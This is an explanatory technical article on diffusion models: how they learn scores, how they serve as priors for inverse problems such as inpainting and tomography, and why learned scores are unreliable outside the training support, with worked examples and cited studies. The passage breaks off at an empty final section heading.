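# Diffusion models outside their training support: how they fail and what is guaranteed

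## How a diffusion model learns a score and serves as a prior

A diffusion model generates new data, such as photographs, speech or medical scans, by starting from random noise and using a neural network to remove the noise in many small steps. To train the network, engineers add noise to real examples and adjust the network until it recovers the originals well. A scientist who has only an incomplete measurement of an object can also use the model's information about what such objects usually look like, which statisticians call a prior, to fill in what the measurement leaves open.

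Both uses require the network to be accurate at every point where the sampler evaluates it. Some of these points can lie outside the region the training data cover, where the model's behavior depends on what it learned.

### Noise and the score

Let x_0 be a training example written as a list of numbers (3,072 of them for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels), and let p_0 be the distribution that the examples come from. The noising process adds Gaussian noise:

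x_t = x_0 + σ_t z, with z drawn from N(0, I).

Here N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution with the same dimension as x_0, and the noise level σ_t grows with the time t, from almost zero to a value large enough to hide the example. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, used ten levels, from σ = 0.01, which is barely visible when pixel values run from 0 to 1, up to σ = 1. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the separate levels with a continuous range. Some models also shrink x_0 as they add noise, but dividing x_t by the shrinkage factor restores the form above.

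At each noise level the noisy examples have a distribution of their own, p_t, with density

p_t(x) = ∫ N(x; x_0, σ_t² I) p_0(x_0) dx_0.

These distributions are the training marginals. Each marginal p_t is the data distribution p_0 blurred by a Gaussian of width σ_t. At low noise p_t is nearly the same as p_0, and at high noise it is close to a Gaussian.

The score of p_t is the gradient ∇log p_t(x), a vector that points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. A density model needs a constant that makes the density integrate to one, and this constant is usually infeasible to compute in thousands of dimensions. Taking the gradient of the log-density removes the constant, so a model of the score doesn't need it. Real images probably occupy a low-dimensional set within the space of all pixel arrays, in which case p_0 has no density in the full space to differentiate. Adding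 Gaussian noise spreads the distribution over the whole space, so the score of p_t exists everywhere for t > 0.

### Why a denoiser learns the score

Nobody can read the score off a training set directly. What makes it learnable is an identity known as Tweedie's formula:

E[x_0 | x_t] = x_t + σ_t² ∇log p_t(x_t).

On the left stands the average of all the clean examples that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. The derivation is short. Differentiating the integral for p_t with respect to x_t brings down a factor (x_0 − x_t)/σ_t² from the Gaussian. Dividing by p_t(x_t) turns the integral into an average over x_0 given x_t, so that

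∇log p_t(x_t) = (E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t)/σ_t²,

and rearranging gives the formula.

For example, suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ_t = 2. Then p_t is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + 4 = 5, and its score at x is −x/5. At a noisy value x_t = 5, the score is −1, so Tweedie's formula gives 5 + 4 × (−1) = 1 as the best estimate of the clean value and the remaining 4 as the estimated noise.

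So whoever has a good denoiser has the score. Write D_θ(x_t, t) for a network with parameters θ that takes a noisy example and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean one. Training minimises the denoising loss

L(θ) = E[ w(t) ‖D_θ(x_t, t) − x_0‖² ],

where E averages over training examples x_0, noise draws z and noise levels t, and w(t) is a positive weight. The function that minimises a mean squared error is the conditional mean, so the ideal denoiser is E[x_0 | x_t]. The learned score then follows by subtraction, as *Measurement Score-Based Diffusion Model* (2025) sets out in the same notation:

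s_θ(x_t, t) = (D_θ(x_t, t) − x_t)/σ_t².

One can also write the loss directly in terms of the score. At a fixed noise level, and up to a constant factor, it equals the left-hand side of

E ‖s_θ(x_t, t) − (x_0 − x_t)/σ_t²‖² = E ‖s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇log p_t(x_t)‖² + C,

where C does not depend on θ. Pascal Vincent proved this equivalence in 2011, and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give a modern account of it. Expanding both squares shows why it holds. The terms in ‖s_θ‖² are identical. The cross terms agree because, by Tweedie's formula, the average of (x_0 − x_t)/σ_t² given x_t is exactly the true score. Everything left over is free of θ.

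The average on the right runs over x_t drawn from p_t, so training minimises the squared score error *averaged over the training marginals*. A score error at a point counts in proportion to the probability that p_t assigns to the neighbourhood of that point. Where noised examples are sparse, even a large error adds little to the loss. The weight w(t) only changes how much each noise level counts relative to the others. Song and Ermon observed that the length of a trained score grows roughly as 1/σ_t, so they multiplied the squared score error by σ_t² to make every noise level contribute about equally.

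### Two ways to sample

To generate an example, one starts from pure noise with variance σ_T², where T is the final time, and runs the noising process backwards. The mathematician Brian Anderson showed in 1982 that the reverse of a diffusion process is again a diffusion process, and Song and colleagues built their framework on his result. For the noising process above, the reverse stochastic equation is

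dx = −(dσ_t²/dt) ∇log p_t(x) dt + √(dσ_t²/dt) dw,

solved from t = T down to t = 0, where w is Brownian motion, the continuous accumulation of small independent Gaussian shocks. Because dt is negative on the way down, the score term moves x uphill in log-density. The fresh noise keeps the samples from all collapsing onto the peaks. The only unknown in the equation is the score, and the sampler puts s_θ in its place.

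There is also a deterministic version, the probability flow equation:

dx = −½ (dσ_t²/dt) ∇log p_t(x) dt.

The extra factor of one half comes from how noise spreads a density. In the forward direction, p_t changes at the rate ½(dσ_t²/dt) Δp_t, where Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives. A deterministic flow with velocity −½(dσ_t²/dt) ∇log p_t produces the same change, since p_t ∇log p_t = ∇p_t. Individual points follow different paths under the two equations, but with exact scores and the right starting distribution, both give the marginal p_t at every time t.

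The deterministic sampler moves x_t toward the denoiser's estimate, D_θ(x_t, t), in steps. A simple numerical step that halves the noise level moves x_t halfway to that estimate. The network then produces a new estimate from the new point, and the procedure repeats.

Real samplers take finite steps, and the two equations then perform differently. Song and colleagues compared them at 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). For the noising process used here, the stochastic sampler reached 4.79 and the deterministic one 15.41. When they added a corrective step after each ordinary one, a small random move along the score at a fixed noise level, the figures fell to 3.60 and 3.51. One advantage of the deterministic equation is that it runs in either direction,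 so it can map an image back to the noise that would generate it. Another is that it can be used to compute the probability density that the model gives to any image.

The network is trained on noised examples, but during generation with either sampler, its inputs are points the sampler has reached. If the scores and the integration were perfect, these points would have the same distribution p_t as the noised examples at each noise level.

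### Inverse problems and the posterior score

In an inverse problem, somebody wants an unknown signal x and has a measurement

y = A(x) + noise.

The map A, called the forward operator, describes the instrument and can usually be treated as known. In inpainting, A deletes part of an image, and the task is to fill in the missing part. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022) includes one version that hides a box of 128 × 128 pixels and another that hides 92 per cent of all pixels. In computed tomography, x is a cross-section of a body and A(x) is a list of X-ray absorptions, each summed along a straight line through the cross-section. Scanning from only a few angles exposes the patient to less radiation, but many cross-sections then fit the data equally well. When A is linear, the changes to x that leave A(x) unchanged form the null space of A. In inpainting,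 these are the changes to the hidden pixels.

No amount of care in fitting y can settle what lies in the null space. That is the work of the prior. Older methods used handmade priors, for example a preference for images with few sharp edges. A diffusion model offers a prior learned from examples, and Bayes' rule combines it with the measurement:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of the signal after the measurement has come in. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to x removes p(y), which does not depend on x, and leaves a sum:

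∇log p(x | y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y | x).

The prior term comes from the diffusion model, and the measurement term comes from the physics of the instrument. For a linear A and Gaussian noise of variance η², the measurement term is Aᵀ(y − Ax)/η², which moves x to reduce the mismatch between Ax and y. The main appeal of diffusion priors is that this separation allows one network, trained once without reference to A, to be used for inpainting, deblurring and tomography of the same kind of image.

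A diffusion sampler, however, needs the posterior score at every noise level:

∇log p_t(x_t | y) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log p_t(y | x_t).

The prior term is still the learned score. The measurement term has become difficult, because y depends on the clean signal and the sampler has only the noisy x_t. Written out,

p_t(y | x_t) = ∫ p(y | x_0) p(x_0 | x_t) dx_0,

an average over every clean signal compatible with x_t, which is too expensive to compute at each step. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, identify this smoothed measurement term as the main difficulty in using diffusion models for posterior sampling, and they count the common ways around it as heuristics.

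### Diffusion posterior sampling and guidance

The best-known way to approximate p_t(y | x_t) is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), the method used in the 2022 inpainting tests. It replaces the average over clean signals with a single signal, the denoised estimate x̂_0 = D_θ(x_t, t), so that p_t(y | x_t) ≈ p(y | x̂_0). At each step the sampler makes its ordinary reverse move, computes x̂_0, and measures the misfit ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖². It then shifts the point against the gradient of that misfit with respect to x_t, computed by differentiating through the network. A must be differentiable but need not be linear. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) builds on DPS for electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the conductivity inside a body from electrical measurements at its surface.

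The shortcut ignores how uncertain x̂_0 is. In the one-dimensional example above, the clean value given x_t = 5 has mean 1 and variance 0.8. If an instrument measures that value directly with noise variance 0.04, the correct measurement term divides the misfit by 0.84, the sum of the two variances. DPS divides it by 0.04, so its pull toward the measurement is 21 times too strong at that noise level. In practice, users tune the strength of the pull by hand. Newer samplers instead move through a chosen sequence of distributions and let the samples settle at each one. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, report that this gives more accurate posterior samples.

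DPS is one instance of guidance, which adds a term to the learned score to steer the sampler. In classifier guidance the extra term is ω ∇log p_t(c | x_t), where c is a label such as "horse", a separate classifier supplies the probability, and ω sets the strength. At ω = 1 this is Bayes' rule again. Larger values give samples that fit the label more closely and vary less. Classifier-free guidance instead trains one network both with and without the label, typically dropping the label in a tenth of the training cases. The sampler then uses ω times the labelled score plus (1 − ω) times the unlabelled one. The added term can also come from the gradient of a reward or a loss. Lai and colleagues point out that, even when every score is exact, the deterministic sampler steered by such a loss does not in general draw from the distribution that the modified score appears to describe.

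### What can be out of distribution

Something is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. In a reconstruction, the term can apply to three objects.

The *query point* is the noisy point x_t at which the sampler evaluates the network. It is OOD when it comes from a distribution other than p_t, the distribution of training inputs at that noise level. The most important case is a query point in a region where p_t has very little probability. This can happen even when the signal itself is typical of the training data, because DPS and other forms of guidance shift x_t in a way that was absent in training.

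The *observation* is the measurement y. The prior and the forward operator imply a distribution of measurements, p(y) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x) dx, and y is OOD when it comes from a different distribution. This can happen because the signal is unusual or because the instrument or its noise is described incorrectly.

The *true signal* is the x that produced the measurement. It is OOD when signals of its kind come from a distribution other than the one behind the training set, and the prior is then mismatched. This is a routine risk with scientific priors, because their training images often come from simulations. For example, researchers have reconstructed images of the black hole M87* with priors trained on simulated black holes, although the true distribution of such images is unknown. Wang and Bouman therefore separate whether an observation is compatible with a given prior from which assumption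 in the prior is wrong. A measurement can look compatible with the prior even when the true signal is OOD. If an inpainting mask covers the only unusual feature of a photograph, for instance, the visible pixels may look normal.

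## What it means to be outside the training support

Roughly, the support of a distribution is the set of points where its samples can fall. Formally, a point x belongs to the support of a distribution μ when every open set around x, however small, has positive probability under μ (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). For images and other data represented as lists of numbers, the support is the smallest closed set that contains all of the probability. The support of the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is the whole interval, including both endpoints. If a distribution picks one example at random from a finite training set, its support is the set of those examples.

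A clean photograph can therefore lie outside the support of a collection of photographs. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so the support of p_t is the whole space at every t > 0, and no query point can lie outside it. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the Gaussian steps of the stochastic sampler also give the model's own distribution a positive density everywhere. Strictly speaking, then, a picture of a galaxy and a screen of static are both within the support of a model trained on dogs.

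### Effective support

A more useful concept is the effective support, the region where a distribution has enough probability for a training set of realistic size to contain examples. If a region has probability m, then n independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, or about e^(−nm) when m is small. With 50,000 training images, a region of probability one in 50,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples, and a region of probability one in five million has a 99 per cent chance. The effective support has no sharp boundary, and it grows with the training set.

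Statisticians use similar notions for distributions over separate categories. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024) defines the ε-effective support size as the smallest number of categories that hold all but a fraction ε of the probability. The definition excludes some categories because a huge number of them can share a negligible amount of probability.

For continuous data, a density cutoff is a useful rule of thumb for where the training support ends, but it can mislead in many dimensions. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) uses a similar criterion for diffusion models, calling a target distribution OOD when its typical samples lie in low-density regions of the training distributions. A cutoff fails, for example, on the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, which has its highest density at the origin even though practically all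 of its samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 away from it. The cutoff would put the origin inside the support, although no training set would ever contain a point near it.

Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, use a relative threshold instead of an absolute one. They study generative models that miss part of a physical distribution p, and they count a point as covered by the model's density q when q(x) > ε p(x). An absolute threshold fails in their setting too, because if p is spread thinly over a very large region, even a perfect copy of p would fall below the threshold everywhere. To apply their definition to a diffusion sampler, we can take q to be the training marginal p_t and p to be the distribution of the sampler's query points. A query point is then outside the support when queries fall near it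 far more often than training examples did.

### One point at several noise levels

Suppose the training data follow N(0, 1) and the query point is 8. At noise level σ, the noised training data follow N(0, 1 + σ²), so the point lies 8/√(1 + σ²) standard deviations from the mean.

| Noise level σ | Standard deviations from the mean | Share of noised training examples beyond 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.96 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
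| 1 | 5.66 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 2.53 | 0.6 per cent |
| 10 | 0.80 | 21 per cent |

At σ = 10, a fifth of noised examples lie beyond 8, but at σ = 0.1, even a trillion examples would almost certainly include none that far out. A sampler can therefore go from well inside the effective support to far outside it as the noise level falls.

Even when a noisy input is inside the training support, the network's estimate can be far from an unusual true signal. Suppose the true signal is 8, and at σ = 10 the noisy point also happens to be 8. Tweedie's formula gives 8/101 ≈ 0.08 as the best estimate of the clean value. A well-trained network matches this estimate, which is far from the truth because the prior outweighs such a noisy input. At σ = 0.1, the formula gives 8/1.01 ≈ 7.92 for the same noisy point, which is close to the truth, but the network had no examples to learn this from.

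When the number of dimensions d is large, Gaussian noise at level σ has a length close to σ√d, so the noised copies of a training image lie in a thin shell of that radius around it. For a small colour image with d = 3,072, the radius is about 55σ and typically varies by only 0.7σ. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls the union of these shells across all training images the supervision region.

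A new image at a distance of 10 from the nearest training image typically differs from it by 0.18 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise is almost perpendicular to that difference, so the noised new image lies √(100 + 3,072σ²) from the training image. At σ = 0.1, this distance is 11.4, about twice the shell's radius of 5.5. At σ = 10, it exceeds the radius of 554 by only 0.09, far less than the shell's thickness.

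Song, Kim and colleagues measured how far SiT-XL, a large image generator trained on the ImageNet photo collection, moves from the shells. They divided the distance between a query point and a training image by the shell's radius, choosing the training image that brought the ratio closest to 1. For noised training images, the ratio stays near 1. During generation, it rises above 1 after the first few steps. So most of the ordinary generation process takes place outside the supervision region, and the model still produces good images.

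This makes the shells too strict a boundary for failure. They surround individual training images, so at low noise a new photograph falls outside them whether or not it is of a familiar kind. How well a network generalizes to new points also depends on the network itself, and no definition based on probability alone can capture that dependence.

### Familiar cases in new proportions, and new cases

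Suppose 10 per cent of the scans in a training set contain a tumour, and at a new clinic 50 per cent do. The tumours look alike in both places. This shift is within the support because only the proportions of familiar cases have changed. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes such shifts by a bound κ on the ratio of the new density to the training density. Average error at the new clinic is the training average with each case reweighted by that ratio, so it can be at most κ times the training error, or five times in this example.

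Support mismatch occurs when the new distribution gives positive probability to a region that has zero probability in training. For example, new scans might show a kind of metal implant that no training scan could contain. In this case no finite κ exists, and without further assumptions the error on such scans can be arbitrarily large.

Further assumptions can sometimes help. Netanyahu and colleagues consider cases where each part is familiar and only the combination is new. For example, suppose every entry in a table is a row factor multiplied by a column factor. If three entries of a two-by-two block are 2, 4 and 3, with 2 in the corner between the other two, the missing entry must be 4 × 3/2 = 6. The researchers prove an error bound for predictors with a generalised form of this structure, provided that the training data cover the known blocks well enough. Their experiments are on regression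 and robot control. Applying the result to images would require assuming that images have such structure, because the training data can't establish it for combinations they lack.

Whether a shift between distributions with the same support behaves like a support mismatch depends on the noise level. Suppose the true signals follow N(8, 1) and the training data follow N(0, 1). After adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the true density at 8 is e^(32/(1+σ²)) times the training density. This ratio is about 1.4 at σ = 10 and about 6 × 10¹³ at σ = 0.1. The supports are identical at both noise levels, but at σ = 0.1 the shift behaves like a support mismatch for any training set that anyone could collect.

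### What the training distribution leaves undetermined

More data from the training distribution cannot resolve support mismatch. Let X be the visible part of an image and A the event that the hidden part contains a tumour. Chen and Xia prove that if the support of the new distribution P′ of X extends beyond the support of the training distribution P, then even perfect knowledge of P leaves many possible values for the average of P(A | X) over P′.

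The proof takes a few lines:

1. Pick a point in the support of P′ but outside the support of P. By the definition of support, some open set U around it has P(U) = 0 and P′(U) > 0.
2. Replace P(A | X = x) by any constant c between 0 and 1 for every x in U, and leave it alone elsewhere.
3. A conditional probability only has to give the right joint probabilities when one integrates it over P. Since P(U) = 0, the replacement changes none of these integrals, so the new function is just as valid as the old one.
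4. The average over P′ now contains the term c·P′(U), which moves as c moves.

The average is arbitrary only within a range of width P′(U), which it covers as c runs from 0 to 1. If 5 per cent of the new clinic's images fall in the unseen region, the average tumour probability is uncertain by five percentage points from this source. For an individual image in the region, any probability is consistent with the training distribution. If a quantity has no upper or lower limit, such as the size of the tumour, even its average can take any value. Theorists often exclude the problem by assumption, for instance by requiring absolute continuity, which means that any set with zero probability in training also has zero probability under the new distribution.

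The lemma applies to clean images and noiseless measurements but not to the ideal denoiser, because p_t is positive everywhere and Tweedie's formula fixes E[x_0 | x_t] at every point. But training enforces that formula very weakly where examples are rare. In the one-dimensional example at σ = 0.1, adding 100 to the ideal denoiser's output at every point beyond 8 raises the expected squared error by 100² × 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻¹². The ideal denoiser's own error is about 0.01, so no practical training run could correct the change, and the score error beyond 8 can be very large.

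### Encoding an image the model would never generate

A model trained on faces can use the probability flow equation to turn a picture of something else into noise and back without mangling it. This seems to contradict the points above. Practitioners call turning the image into noise inversion, and the resulting noise is the image's code.

Some diffusion models trained on faces can also reconstruct other kinds of images. In *Understanding the Generalization of Pretrained Diffusion Models on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Ramachandran, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2024) used three such models to encode and decode ImageNet photographs, sketches, simple shapes and doodles. The reconstructions had a PSNR of 30.8 to 32.1 decibels, compared with 19.6 to 27.7 for three methods based on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Two of those networks had even been trained on ImageNet.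 All three diffusion models also contain an encoder network, which may partly explain their better results.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, using a plain diffusion model trained only on dog faces. Its mean absolute error was 0.073 on both dogs and human faces, 0.074 on churches and 0.067 on galaxies.

When the velocity in the model's differential equation is smooth, two paths never meet, so each image has exactly one code, and running the equation backwards from that code returns the image. This holds even if the learned score is inaccurate along the path, so a good reconstruction is not evidence that the image is probable under the model.

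In the one-dimensional example, the training data come from N(0, 1) and the flow multiplies a clean value by √(1 + σ²), so at σ = 10 the code of 8 is 80.4. Decoding returns exactly 8, but the code is eight standard deviations above the mean, and random starting noise is that high with a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Adding random noise to 8 would give an ordinary point at σ = 10, whereas deterministic encoding keeps the point eight standard deviations out at every noise level. Ramachandran and colleagues attribute their results to noised images converging to the Gaussian from which sampling starts, so that the codes match it. The example shows that this argument, though sound for random noising, does not extend to deterministic codes.

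An improbable image can also have a code that looks ordinary. For example, if the training data form two narrow peaks at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The flow preserves probability, so this interval comes from an interval of standard normal noise around zero that is only about 7 × 10⁻⁷ wide. Noise values near zero are ordinary, but the chance of drawing one from such a narrow interval is tiny, and decoding stretches that interval more than a million times.

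*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) identifies this stretching as one reason reconstruction sometimes fails badly, because it amplifies small numerical errors in the code. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a widely used image generator, reconstruction error rose with the measured stretching. A model can therefore reconstruct unfamiliar images well on average and still occasionally fail badly.

The dog model's codes also reflect the gap between what a model can represent and what it generates. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could distinguish the codes of dogs from those of human faces with 97 per cent accuracy, and from those of galaxies with 100 per cent. Some of this separation may be an artefact of inversion. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) reports that even when models invert images they generated themselves, the codes differ from the original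 noise, most of all in smooth areas such as plain sky. A galaxy on a black background has a large smooth area, so the classifier may be partly detecting these inversion errors.

A more direct test is to start from fresh random noise, from which the dog model produces dogs. The output also depends on the sampler. When Zhu and colleagues started from the code of a human face and gradually made the sampler more random, the decoded face looked increasingly like a dog.

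## Why the learned score is unreliable where data are sparse

Training averages the squared score error over the training marginals, so a network can be badly wrong in a sparse region and still have an excellent training loss. For example, an average squared error of 0.01 allows an error of length 100 throughout a region that holds one millionth of the probability.

In practice, training constrains the network even less, because it uses a finite number of noised examples instead of the exact average. If none of them falls in a region, the loss does not depend on the network's output there, so that output results from what the network learned elsewhere.

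### Two clusters with nothing between them

Song and Ermon demonstrated the problem in 2019 on a distribution whose score they could calculate, a mixture of two round Gaussians in the plane:

p_0 = (1/5) N((−5, −5), I) + (4/5) N((5, 5), I).

The network was trained on clean samples using sliced score matching, which needs no added noise because it replaces the unknown true score with derivatives of the network along random directions. When plotted side by side, the learned vectors agreed with the true ones only very close to the two centres.

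The true score at x is a weighted average of the pulls toward the two centres, which are 14.1 apart. Along the line joining them, the pull switches from one centre to the other within a strip about 0.3 wide, near the halfway point. The network had to learn this switch, but only about two samples in a trillion fall in the strip, so no realistic training set has samples to show where the switch is or how sharp it is.

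The strip is also nearly the only place where the score depends on how common each cluster is. Close to (−5, −5), the density is practically a constant times a single Gaussian, and the constant does not affect the score. Changing the weights from one half each to 1/5 and 4/5 moves the strip by 0.1 and has almost no effect on the score elsewhere. Even exact scores can therefore give the wrong proportions. Song and Ermon sampled this mixture with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds fresh noise. Although they used the true score of the clean data, the two clusters came out in the wrong ratio because samples hardly ever cross the gap.

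### How noise fills the gap, and why the problem returns

Adding noise to the training data puts examples in the gap between the two clusters and makes the score there easier to learn. At σ = 5, about 8 per cent of the noised examples cross the midpoint, and the score's pull shifts from one cluster to the other over about 8 units. At σ = 1, only three in ten million cross it, and the shift takes place within 0.6 units.

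Song and Ermon therefore trained one network at many noise levels and started sampling at the highest. At that level the clusters overlap, so samples can divide between them in the right proportions. By the time the noise is low enough for a gap to open between them, most samples are already on the correct side and don't need to cross it. With exact scores, this procedure accurately recovered the clusters' weights of 1/5 and 4/5.

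At low noise, the gap is almost as empty as in the clean data. The score also becomes harder to learn near the data, because the score error is the denoiser's error divided by σ². A denoiser that is off by 0.001 has a score error of 0.001 at σ = 1 and 10 at σ = 0.01.

### Later tests with known scores

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the comparison with networks trained on noised data. They drew 100,000 points from each of three two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures and compared three ways to train a network. The first network was a plain denoiser, which minimised the distance between its output and the clean point. The other two learned the score explicitly, one by denoising score matching and one by sliced score matching. Pavlova and Wei then grouped the test points by their distance from the cluster centres (close, intermediate or far) and measured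 the score error in each group.

The results depended on the shape of the data:

| Mixture | Plain denoiser | Explicit score-matching networks |
|---|---|---|
| Round, well-separated clusters | Low error, even in sparse regions | Low error, even in sparse regions |
| Long, thin clusters | Large errors, especially in the sparse tails | Much smaller errors in the tails |
| Twelve ellipses arranged in a spiral | Paths cut straight toward the centre | Paths cut straight toward the centre |

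A network can learn a good score even where data are sparse. Far from a round cluster, the true score is a simple function that points back to the centre, and a network can extend it correctly from its training points. The spiral's score has no such simple extension, and all three networks failed on it despite the large training set.

Explicit score matching did better on the thin clusters, even though a perfect denoiser and a perfect score network contain the same information. The denoising score-matching loss that Pavlova and Wei used equals the plain denoiser's loss divided by σ⁴, which puts far more weight on low noise levels. This weighting is a likely cause of the advantage, though the experiment did not isolate it.

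Pavlova and Wei also looked at faces, for which nobody knows the true score. They trained two denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 portraits from CelebA and gave both the same noisy images. At σ = 1 the two networks moved the images in nearly the same direction. At σ = 0.001 the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.55, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two accurate scores would agree, so at least one of the networks was substantially wrong. Explicit score matching reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

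These test points were ordinary portraits with a little noise, so the low-noise problem also occurs outside the gaps between clusters. On both training and test images, the denoiser barely improved the image at σ = 0.05, and at lower noise levels its output was further from the clean original than the noisy input was.

### What estimation theory guarantees

Statisticians have worked out how accurately anyone can estimate a score from n examples. *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the data distribution is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails fall off at least as fast as those of some Gaussian. Several earlier proofs also required the density to stay above a positive constant throughout its support, which rules out clusters with nearly empty space between them.

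Let b measure the width of the data distribution and d its number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues construct an estimator ŝ_t from smoothed counts of the noised examples, and they prove that

E ∫ ‖ŝ_t(x) − ∇log p_t(x)‖² p_t(x) dx ≤ C (log n)^c (σ_t^d + b^d) / (n σ_t^(d+2)),

where E averages over training sets, and C and c do not depend on n or σ_t. When the noise is small compared with b, halving it multiplies the bound by 2^(d+2). In ten dimensions that is a factor of 4,096, and one would need about that many times more examples to keep the same guarantee. The bound becomes infinite at zero noise, so the sampler in their analysis stops slightly early.

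The integral weights the error by p_t(x), so the guarantee is only an average one, and errors where p_t(x) is small get little weight. The estimator can therefore return zero wherever the estimated density is below 1/(nσ_t^d), and it does so because too few examples lie nearby to estimate the score.

For 50,000 examples from N(0, 1) and σ = 0.1, the density of the noised data falls below the cutoff of 0.0002 at about 3.9 from the mean. Beyond that distance the estimator returns zero, although the true score at x = 8 is −7.9. These zeros add only about 0.0016 to the average squared error, compared with an average squared score of about 1. An estimator can therefore have a nearly optimal error rate and still give no information about the score in sparse regions.

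Distance between clusters is a separate difficulty. *On the Generalization Properties of Diffusion Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses two one-dimensional Gaussians centred at −μ and μ, using a simplified network in which training changes only the last layer. The paper's upper bound on the gap between the learned and true distributions grows as a polynomial in μ, but this doesn't prove that the actual error grows.

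Their simulations suggest that it does. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on 1,000 samples. With the clusters 6 apart, the network learned both, and the match was best after about 800 passes through the data. With the clusters 30 apart, the match was best after 100 passes but still poor. Later in training, the model put nearly all its probability on one cluster. As in Song and Ermon's mixture, the network could learn where the clusters were but not how common each one was. The largest noise level probably matters too, because clusters 30 apart overlap only when the noise is about as large as that distance.

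Li and colleagues also grouped the MNIST handwritten digits into clusters. They trained one standard image network on the two clusters farthest apart and another on the two nearest. The network trained on the distant pair had a higher training loss and produced worse digits. But the pairs may also differ in ways other than distance, such as how varied their digits are.

### What determines the output away from the data

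The empirical score, which is the score of a finite training set with noise added, has an exact formula. A sampler that used it would only reproduce the training examples. The network has to depart from the empirical score somewhere to generate anything new, so departing from it isn't necessarily an error relative to the distribution the data came from.

Song, Kim and colleagues compared four sizes of the SiT model on ImageNet to measure where image generators depart from the empirical score. Larger models matched the empirical score more closely inside the thin shells where noised training images lie, but departed further from it outside. When they started the sampler from a noised training image, it returned that image at all but the highest noise levels. The model had thus almost memorized the score inside the shells, and its new images came from its behavior outside them.

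Another experiment varied how much of the space the training inputs covered. Networks were trained to match the empirical score of a subset of ImageNet. They generated new images when the inputs were noised images from that subset, but mostly reproduced the subset when the inputs came from a much larger set with the same target. Useful generalization and errors therefore both come from the freedom that training leaves in sparse regions.

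The score a network learns outside the shells depends partly on its architecture. Song, Kim and colleagues found that networks with more convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, produced better images at the same training loss. They also tested a training term that aligns a network's internal features with those of a separate image encoder. The term hardly changed the score inside the shells but changed it greatly outside, and image quality improved. Training loss alone therefore doesn't measure how well a network extrapolates.

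Classifier-free guidance relies on this extrapolation when it amplifies the difference between the scores with and without the label. On noised training images, the two empirical scores are almost identical at most noise levels, but the learned scores differ clearly at the points the sampler visits. Most of the difference that guidance amplifies therefore comes from regions where training did not directly determine either score.

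### Generalization through variance

Vastola (2025), in *Generalization Through Variance*, proposes that noise in the training target also shapes the score between examples. The target (x_0 − x_t)/σ_t² equals the score only on average, and the spread around that average varies from place to place. Given x_t, the covariance of the target is

C(x_t) = I/σ_t² + ∇²log p_t(x_t),

where ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives.

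With two training points, −1 and 1, and σ = 0.3, a noised example at 0 could have come from either point, so its target is equally likely to be 11.1 or −11.1. An example at 1 almost certainly came from the point 1, so its target is almost always 0. An example at 8 almost certainly came from 1 too, so its target also has almost no spread. The target's spread is therefore concentrated between training points and nearly vanishes both near a single point and far from all of them.

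Vastola's theory describes what a typical trained model generates, averaged over the random draws used in training. In this average, errors in the learned score act like extra noise in the deterministic sampler, and this noise is strongest where the training target was noisiest. The result resembles the training distribution with some of its gaps filled in. When the model is a weighted sum of F fixed functions and is trained on P noised examples, the effect is proportional to F/P, so it disappears as P grows with F fixed.

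The choice of functions determines which gaps the model fills. Vastola trained 100 such models on the four corners of a square. The samples filled in either the square's sides or a cross through its middle, depending on the functions and on how he rotated the square. The theory covers these models and very wide networks whose weights barely change in training, but not the networks people use to generate images.

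Evidence suggests that target noise matters little for images. Bertrand and colleagues (2025) reject it as the source of generalization in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In the subset experiment of Song, Kim and colleagues, networks still generated new images when trained to match the exact empirical score, which has no noise. In their measurements, the shells around different ImageNet images hardly overlap at most noise levels, so a noised image nearly always has only one plausible source. This may explain why target noise has little effect, since Vastola's mechanism would have little of it to act on except at high noise levels.

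### Samples that fall between modes

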